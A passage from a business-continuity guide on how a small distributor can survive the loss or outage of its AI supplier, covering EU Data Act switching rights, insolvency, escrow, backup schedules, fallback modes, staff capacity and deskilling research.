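None of these rules bind a pump distributor, but an AI supplier with banks among its customers will have suitable terms ready. The distributor can ask for the same terms, which is easier than negotiating its own. The GDPR already requires a supplier that processes personal data on the distributor's behalf to delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever the distributor chooses.

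### Switching under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act helps customers of any size. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers "data processing services", which in practice means cloud services, as Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) explains. The definition doesn't mention AI, but a hosted AI model will often fit it.

The contract can require no more than two months' notice before a switch begins. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move and must keep the service running meanwhile. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, the supplier can explain why and take up to seven months. Afterwards the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. If the distributor gave two months' notice on 1 March 2027, the move would start on 1 May and end by 31 May, or by 1 December if the supplier showed that it needed the full seven months. With the normal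 30-day move, the distributor could retrieve its data until at least 30 June.

From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for the switch itself, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that it remains unclear which related charges are still allowed.

The right to export covers the data a customer puts in and gets out, and the data its use generates, but not the supplier's trade secrets. The distributor could therefore demand its refund decisions and chat records, but the supplier would probably refuse to hand over the customised model.

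The proposed Digital Omnibus, which would also rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, may weaken these rights. It would relax the switching duties for some custom-made services, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early, according to Greenberg Traurig. The EU hasn't adopted these changes, so the original rules still apply.

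The Act is designed for customers leaving a supplier that is still operating. Its deadlines run for months, whereas Windsurf had less than a week. The deadlines also can't make a bankrupt supplier hire someone to prepare the export.

### Why insolvency can defeat a promise

The terms above are all promises by the supplier, and insolvency law may release the supplier from them. In a US bankruptcy, a company can keep the contracts that benefit it and reject others, as Chafetz and colleagues explain. Rejection counts as a breach of contract, but the customer usually gets only a claim for damages, which ranks alongside the company's other unsecured debts. To use invented figures, if the distributor claimed €50,000 and unsecured creditors received 4% of what they were owed, it would get €2,000, perhaps years later. National laws in Europe differ, but many also allow an administrator to stop performing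 a contract.

A right that the customer can use without the supplier's help is much safer than the supplier's promise to keep working. The US Supreme Court held in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019) that a bankrupt company's rejection of a contract doesn't take back a licence it had already granted. A customer with a licensed copy of a program can therefore normally keep using it. The distributor has no copy of the model it rents, so a surviving right to use the model would be of little use once the servers were off.

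Clauses that take effect on insolvency are also risky. US law generally overrides a clause that ends or changes a contract merely because one side has gone bankrupt. The distributor's exit rights are safer if they are tied to an earlier event, such as two days without service or one missed data export. Even then, the distributor may need the court's permission to end the contract once the supplier has filed for bankruptcy.

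Chafetz and colleagues stress that an insolvent company can sell only the rights it had. The contract should therefore state that the distributor's data, instructions and test cases belong to the distributor, and that the supplier may use them only to provide the service. Character.AI relied on its privacy policy to justify the transfer of users' data, so the distributor should also check the supplier's privacy policy for a sentence that lets the supplier pass on data when it sells its business.

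A sale can stop the service even if the buyer wants to continue it. If a small supplier built its product on another company's model, it often can't transfer its licence for that model to a buyer without the model owner's consent. The buyer might then acquire the distributor's contract and the supplier's software without the right to use the model that the software needs.

### What escrow can do for a hosted model

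In *software escrow*, a supplier deposits its source code with an independent company, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, for instance if the supplier stops maintaining the software. Escrow works well for a program that the customer already runs on its own computers and only needs to repair.

For a hosted model, the deposit would have to include the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, as well as the source code. A supplier that rents its model from someone else has no right to deposit the weights. The customer would also need suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so running it requires at least six specialised chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A company with 150 employees is unlikely to have the chips or anyone who knows how to run them.

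Escrow makes more sense for the software around the model. Suppose a small firm wrote the program that connects the distributor's agents to its ledger. That firm could deposit the source code, the installation instructions and a list of every outside service the program needs. If the firm closed, the distributor could rent a model directly and hire someone to run the program. Such a deposit would have helped Builder.ai's customers, though they would still have needed new hosting.

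The deposit must be complete and up to date. Before paying for escrow, the distributor should have the escrow company or an outside technician build a working program from the deposit alone. The supplier should update the deposit after each major release. For a simple connection program, negotiating a licensed copy of the code from the start may be cheaper than escrow.

### The distributor's exit schedule

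The schedule below uses invented details to show what the distributor copies in case it loses its AI supplier. The exit account is a storage account in the distributor's own name, with a hosting company unconnected to the AI supplier. The agents cannot access this account. The technician makes the copies, so other people test them.

| What | How often | Where to | Who tests it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
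| Instructions and a written description of each workflow | After every approved change | Exit account | Customer service manager, every quarter: works through a refund using only the copy |
| Examples used to customise the refund model | After every training round | Exit account | Outside IT contractor, once a year: trains another model with them |
| Documents behind the search index | Every night | Exit account | A clerk, every six months: asks a rebuilt index 20 questions |
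| Agent memory | Every Friday | Exit account | A clerk, every quarter: opens the copy and checks 50 notes for errors |
| Test set | After every change or incident | Exit account and an encrypted drive in the office safe | Finance manager, every quarter: runs it on another company's model |
| Logs of requests and responses | Continuously | The distributor's write-once log store | Bookkeeper, every quarter: reconstructs ten payments |
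| Permissions, connection settings and supplier contracts | After every change | Exit account, with the contracts also on paper | Finance director's deputy, once a year: checks them against the live system |

The intervals determine how much the distributor can lose. If the supplier disappeared on a Thursday evening, the distributor would lose up to six days of agent memory, which would be inconvenient but tolerable. It would lose almost no logs, because its own software records the traffic as it happens.

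The technician should also make an extra copy of everything within a day of warning signs such as takeover reports, the sudden departure of a chief executive, or a support team that stops replying. A false alarm takes only an hour or two of his time. The copies contain personal data, so the distributor has to apply its normal deletion dates to them as well.

Once a year, the contractor should try to rebuild one agent using only the copies, without logging in to the supplier's account. The first attempt will probably fail. For example, the instructions may tell the agent to "use the standard credit check", which somebody defined in a menu on the supplier's website and never wrote down. The owner can then add the missing item to the schedule and have the contractor try again.

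She should also record how long the rebuild takes. If it takes nine working days, the distributor is well prepared for a supplier that gives three months' notice before retiring a model, but not for one that withdraws access with less than a week's notice. In that case, it needs another way to process the refunds and payments until the rebuild is finished.

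## Keeping work going without the supplier

Until the rebuild is finished, the distributor can use *fallback mode*, a prepared way to do the work by hand or with a substitute for the usual AI system. The distributor will probably need it far more often for outages than for a supplier's bankruptcy.

### How long outages last

OpenAI posted its first notice of a fault at 06:36 on 10 June 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The API that other companies' software uses to access its models had recovered by 19:34, and everything else by 22:00. OpenAI had four more incidents within one week of July 2026. It traced the longest to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider (OpenAI, 2026).

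One Anthropic incident in 2026 lasted 46 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026). Another lasted more than nine hours, according to Pingoru's copy of Anthropic's status page, *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) doesn't list the API among the affected services, so customers' own software may have kept working during that incident.

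| Date | What failed | Duration | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | ChatGPT and the API | About 13 hours for the API, over 15 in all | OpenAI |
| 25 February 2026 | Claude's website, developer console and coding agent | 2 hours 24 minutes | Anthropic |
| 25–26 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, including the API | 9 hours 10 minutes, on and off | Pingoru |
| 4 May 2026 | Two Claude models, including the API | 46 minutes | Anthropic |
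| 19 July 2026 | ChatGPT and some requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 57 minutes | OpenAI |
| 21 July 2026 | New sign-ins only | 22 and 10 minutes | OpenAI |
| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, the API and Codex | 6 hours 42 minutes | OpenAI |
| 25 July 2026 | ChatGPT, the API and Codex | 51 and 34 minutes | OpenAI |

Most of these incidents caused errors for some users rather than a complete stop, so many customers lost less time than the table suggests. The distributor could wait out the short ones. But three disrupted an API for more than six hours, which is most of a working day.

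### How long each workflow can wait

Two limits help a company decide which work needs a fallback first. The *recovery time limit*, which IT departments call the recovery time objective, is the longest a workflow may stop before the work resumes in some form. The *data-loss limit*, or recovery point objective, is how much recent data the company can accept losing, measured in time. If the last usable copy dates from 9:00 and the system fails at 9:50, the company loses 50 minutes of data.

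The recovery time limit must leave time to clear the backlog. If suppliers tolerate payments up to two days late and clearing the backlog takes a day, payments must resume within one day. The limits below are invented.

| Workflow | Actions a day | Recovery time limit | Data-loss limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to account records | 100 | 4 hours | None | Deliveries and payments depend on them |
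| Supplier payments | 200 | 1 working day | None | A missing record can lead to a second payment |
| Refunds | 900 | 3 working days | 1 hour | Customers can wait briefly and send a claim again |
| Ranking job applicants | Few | 2 weeks | None | An applicant may never learn that the company lost her application |

Refunds make up three quarters of the daily actions but can wait longer than payments, so volume is a poor guide to urgency. The ranking of applicants can wait longest, but the company must not lose any of the data. Frequent copies are needed to meet a strict data-loss limit, as are people or a substitute on standby if the recovery time limit is short.

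### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Time to start | Suitable work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier's model | Minutes, if the company has already connected and tested it | Most of what the agents do | It makes different errors and may depend on the same cloud |
| A model the company hosts itself | Minutes if the machines are running, otherwise days | Narrow tasks that a small model can handle | Someone has to maintain the hardware and the model |
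| Simple rules | Minutes | Cases where every detail matches | Rules can't interpret a letter or judge an exception |
| Work by hand | An hour or more | Unusual cases and reserved decisions | It is slow, and people may be out of practice |
| Planned suspension | Immediately | Work that can wait | The backlog grows |

A company can combine these approaches. The distributor might suspend the ranking of applicants, use simple rules for the most straightforward refunds and have people handle the rest.

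A second supplier offers less protection if both suppliers depend on the same company. On 18 November 2025, errors blocked many users of OpenAI's websites for about three hours, which OpenAI (2025) blamed on a faulty configuration at an outside networking provider. Anthropic's chat website also failed for about three hours that day, and Anthropic blamed a third-party vendor, according to a copy of its status report (IsDown, *Outage in Anthropic*, 2025). Neither report names the company responsible, but Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a major outage at the same time and was probably the cause of both.

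A clerk who switched from ChatGPT's website to Claude's that morning might have found both down. But OpenAI's API was unaffected, so agents that used it could have carried on. Before paying for a second supplier, the distributor should ask both suppliers which clouds, network providers and sign-in services they rely on.

### Why a substitute starts with less authority

The payment agent is allowed to pay matching invoices of up to €1,000 because of its record with them. A substitute has no such record, and it may make different errors even if its average score is similar.

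Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested upgrades between three OpenAI models by asking each model the same 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions in that test became reliably worse.

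In the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking tolerated small differences in format. Payment software might reject a number with an extra symbol around it, even if a person might not mind. The tests used exam-style questions and covered upgrades from a single supplier, so they don't show how much would change in a switch between suppliers.

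Replacing one supplier's model with another's can more than double the failure rate, even when their success rates differ by only a few percentage points. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek complied in 93.8% to 97.1% of cases after researchers put them under pressure. Swapping one for another changed the rate by 0.7 to 3.3 points, but replacing Gemma with GLM would raise the failure rate from 2.9% to 6.2%.

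A higher error rate also changes the limits in the decision register. The €400 refund limit is based on a 1% error rate. If a substitute were wrong in 2% of cases, with the same review cost and catch rate, the break-even amount would be €2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = €200. The intervention points need new tests too, since a substitute may be confident where the usual agent would have asked for help.

The finance manager can run the 200 past cases in the test set on the substitute and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old model got 194 right and the substitute gets 195. The substitute may have corrected five of the old errors and made four new ones. If one of the new errors is a payment to a fraudster's account, the higher total does not make up for it. She should also run each case several times, because the answers can vary between runs.

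The instructions may need changes before the test. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a framework for replacing models in commercial products, points out that a good model can do badly with instructions that don't suit it. Suppliers retire old models, which has forced replacements roughly every 12 months, so the distributor will need this test even if its supplier never fails.

The register should list the fallback limits in advance. The distributor might let the substitute grant refunds of up to €100 and prepare supplier payments, but not make them. If the failure lasts for weeks, the owner can relax these limits in stages, as she would for any new agent.

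### What twelve people can handle

The distributor's four clerks can't replace its agents, so suppose it has trained eight other employees to help. Each of the twelve works six hours a day on the agents' tasks and needs ten minutes per action, including any check by a second person. These figures are invented. The daily capacity is

people × hours × 60 ÷ minutes per action = 12 × 6 × 60 ÷ 10 = 432 actions.

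That is 432 actions a day, or 36% of the usual 1,200. The other 768 wait each day, so the backlog reaches 2,304 after three days. The four clerks alone would complete 144 actions a day, and the backlog would reach 3,168 over the same period.

The register already lists the types of decision, so the owners can add the recovery time limits and use the register to decide what to do first. Each day, the staff would make the 100 account changes, then the 200 supplier payments, which would leave time for 132 refunds. After three days, the backlog would be all refunds, worth about €138,000 at €60 each. Even if the staff took the oldest claims first, they would need almost seven days to finish the first day's 900, which is longer than the three-day limit.

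Simple rules can reduce this backlog. A program could grant a refund if the warehouse has scanned the returned item, the amount is below €100 and matches the original payment, and the money goes back to the same card. If this settled 600 refunds a day, the backlog after three days would be 504. Only refunds claimed in the first two days would then meet the limit, so a longer failure would require a substitute model or temporary staff.

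Fallback mode doesn't change who may decide. The finance manager still approves larger payments, and reserved decisions stay with the same people. Each of the eight helpers needs their own login, with low limits and an end date.

### Whether people keep the skill to take over

The figure of ten minutes per action holds only if people still know how to do the work. The best-known evidence that AI use can weaken skills comes from a 2025 study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards.

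Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients in the before and after groups differed, and that two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly.

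van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task when AI takes over one part. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Some of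 the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

The two studies also measured different situations, since the Polish doctors still used AI for some patients and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. An outage is more like the Polish case, because staff suddenly lose AI that they have been using regularly. Even if people recover their skills within weeks, that is too slow to help a company whose fallback lasts three days.

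In experiments with simpler tasks, people did worse immediately after losing an AI assistant than people who had never had one. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without an assistant, which was then removed without warning. In the second experiment, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last problems, compared with 77% in the other group. AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, but people chose how to use the AI, so that may not be what caused the difference. The participants were online volunteers whose pay didn't depend on their answers, so trained clerks might do better.

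A case from accounting is closer to the distributor's work. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm that replaced highly automated accounting software with a simpler program. Its accountants could no longer perform one of their processes without the old software. The researchers warn that workers and managers may not notice such a loss while the automation works. The study covers only one firm, but the distributor could easily have the same problem, and clerks hired after it began using the agents may never have learned the work.

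### Who may start fallback mode

Any clerk can pause an agent, but the owner or her deputy should decide when to start fallback mode, because fallback mode gives work and sometimes new authority to other people and systems. If all the agents fail at once, the managing director decides how to divide the twelve people between operations.

The owner shouldn't start too early, since many outages end before the helpers have logged in. The latest safe moment is

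recovery time limit − time needed to start the fallback.

Account changes have a limit of four hours. If it takes an hour to call people in, the owner must start fallback mode within three hours of the failure. By then, the 46-minute outage in May 2026 would have been over, but the one on 23 July would have continued for more than three and a half hours.

She shouldn't postpone the start because of an optimistic forecast. At 14:54 on 10 June 2025, OpenAI wrote that full recovery might take "another few hours", but it took seven. If the supplier has withdrawn access or gone bankrupt, she has no reason to wait.

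### Running and scoring a drill

van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well staff perform with and without it. The second recommendation matters because good results with AI can hide weak skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people's performance with AI overstated how well they later did alone.

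The distributor could pause its refund agent for two hours every quarter and have the twelve people process real claims by hand, along with ten planted errors. On the same day, the technician could disconnect the usual supplier and run the test set on the substitute. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Target | Result | What the company does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the first finished action | 60 minutes | 95 minutes | Give two helpers the logins they lacked |
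| Time per action | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | Lower the planned capacity from 432 to 308 actions a day |
| Planted errors caught | At least 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Train the helpers on the warranty rules |
| Actions missing from the records | None | 3 | Use one shared log in place of personal spreadsheets |
| Substitute's errors in 200 test cases | At most 4, none of them serious | 3, none of them serious | Keep its fallback limits |

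During the drill, an observer should write down every question the helpers ask, because each one may point to a step missing from the written procedure. The first drill should be announced, but a later one should be unannounced and held on a day when the finance manager is away. Between drills, each helper could process ten cases a month by hand. At ten minutes per case, this would take the twelve helpers a total of 20 hours a month.

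### Returning to the usual system

The first report of recovery may be premature. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI's services recovered at 11:16, but the infrastructure provider's automatic protection against attacks then caused a second wave of errors that lasted until 14:26. During the long Claude outage in March, errors also returned after Anthropic had announced a fix. The distributor could wait until the service has run for two hours without errors and the agent has handled 20 test cases correctly. The owner then decides when to switch back.

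The records have to agree before the agent resumes work, or it may repeat what people have already done.

1. The helpers finish or cancel the cases they have begun and stop taking new ones.
2. The technician turns off the simple rules, the substitute's credentials and the helpers' temporary logins.
3. A clerk enters every action from the fallback log into the normal system, with its original reference number.
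4. The bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank statement and the fallback log.
5. A clerk removes completed requests from the agent's queue and merges duplicates, since customers who waited may have written twice.

A simple sum can reveal missing entries:

requests still open = open at the start + received − completed − withdrawn.

Suppose 40 requests were open when the agents failed, 3,600 arrived over the next three days, the helpers completed 1,296 and nobody withdrew any. The queue should contain 2,344 requests. If it contains 2,351, seven completed requests may still be marked as open, and the agent could pay them again.

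If a substitute model did some of the work, the usual model shouldn't simply take over the substitute's full history. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of related tasks, such as planning a trip. A stronger model that inherited a weaker model's history tended to adopt the weaker model's habits and do worse than it did with its own history. In one pair of models, the stronger model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with a summary, still below its usual level.

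By contrast, a weaker model taking over from a stronger one completed 28.6% of tasks with the full history but only 14.7% with a summary. If its substitute is weaker, the distributor should therefore try passing on the full history when fallback mode starts and a short factual summary when the stronger model resumes. The experiment used simulated shopping, travel and search tasks, so the distributor should check both handovers with its own test set.

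The backlog also needs planning. If 8% of the 2,304 waiting refunds require approval, the clerks will have 184 extra approvals, which will take about 18 hours. The agent will also reach its daily limit of 80 refunds for late delivery almost immediately. The customer service manager could release the backlog over several days and have a clerk check each batch above the limit. Removing the limit would be quicker, but too risky just after a restart.
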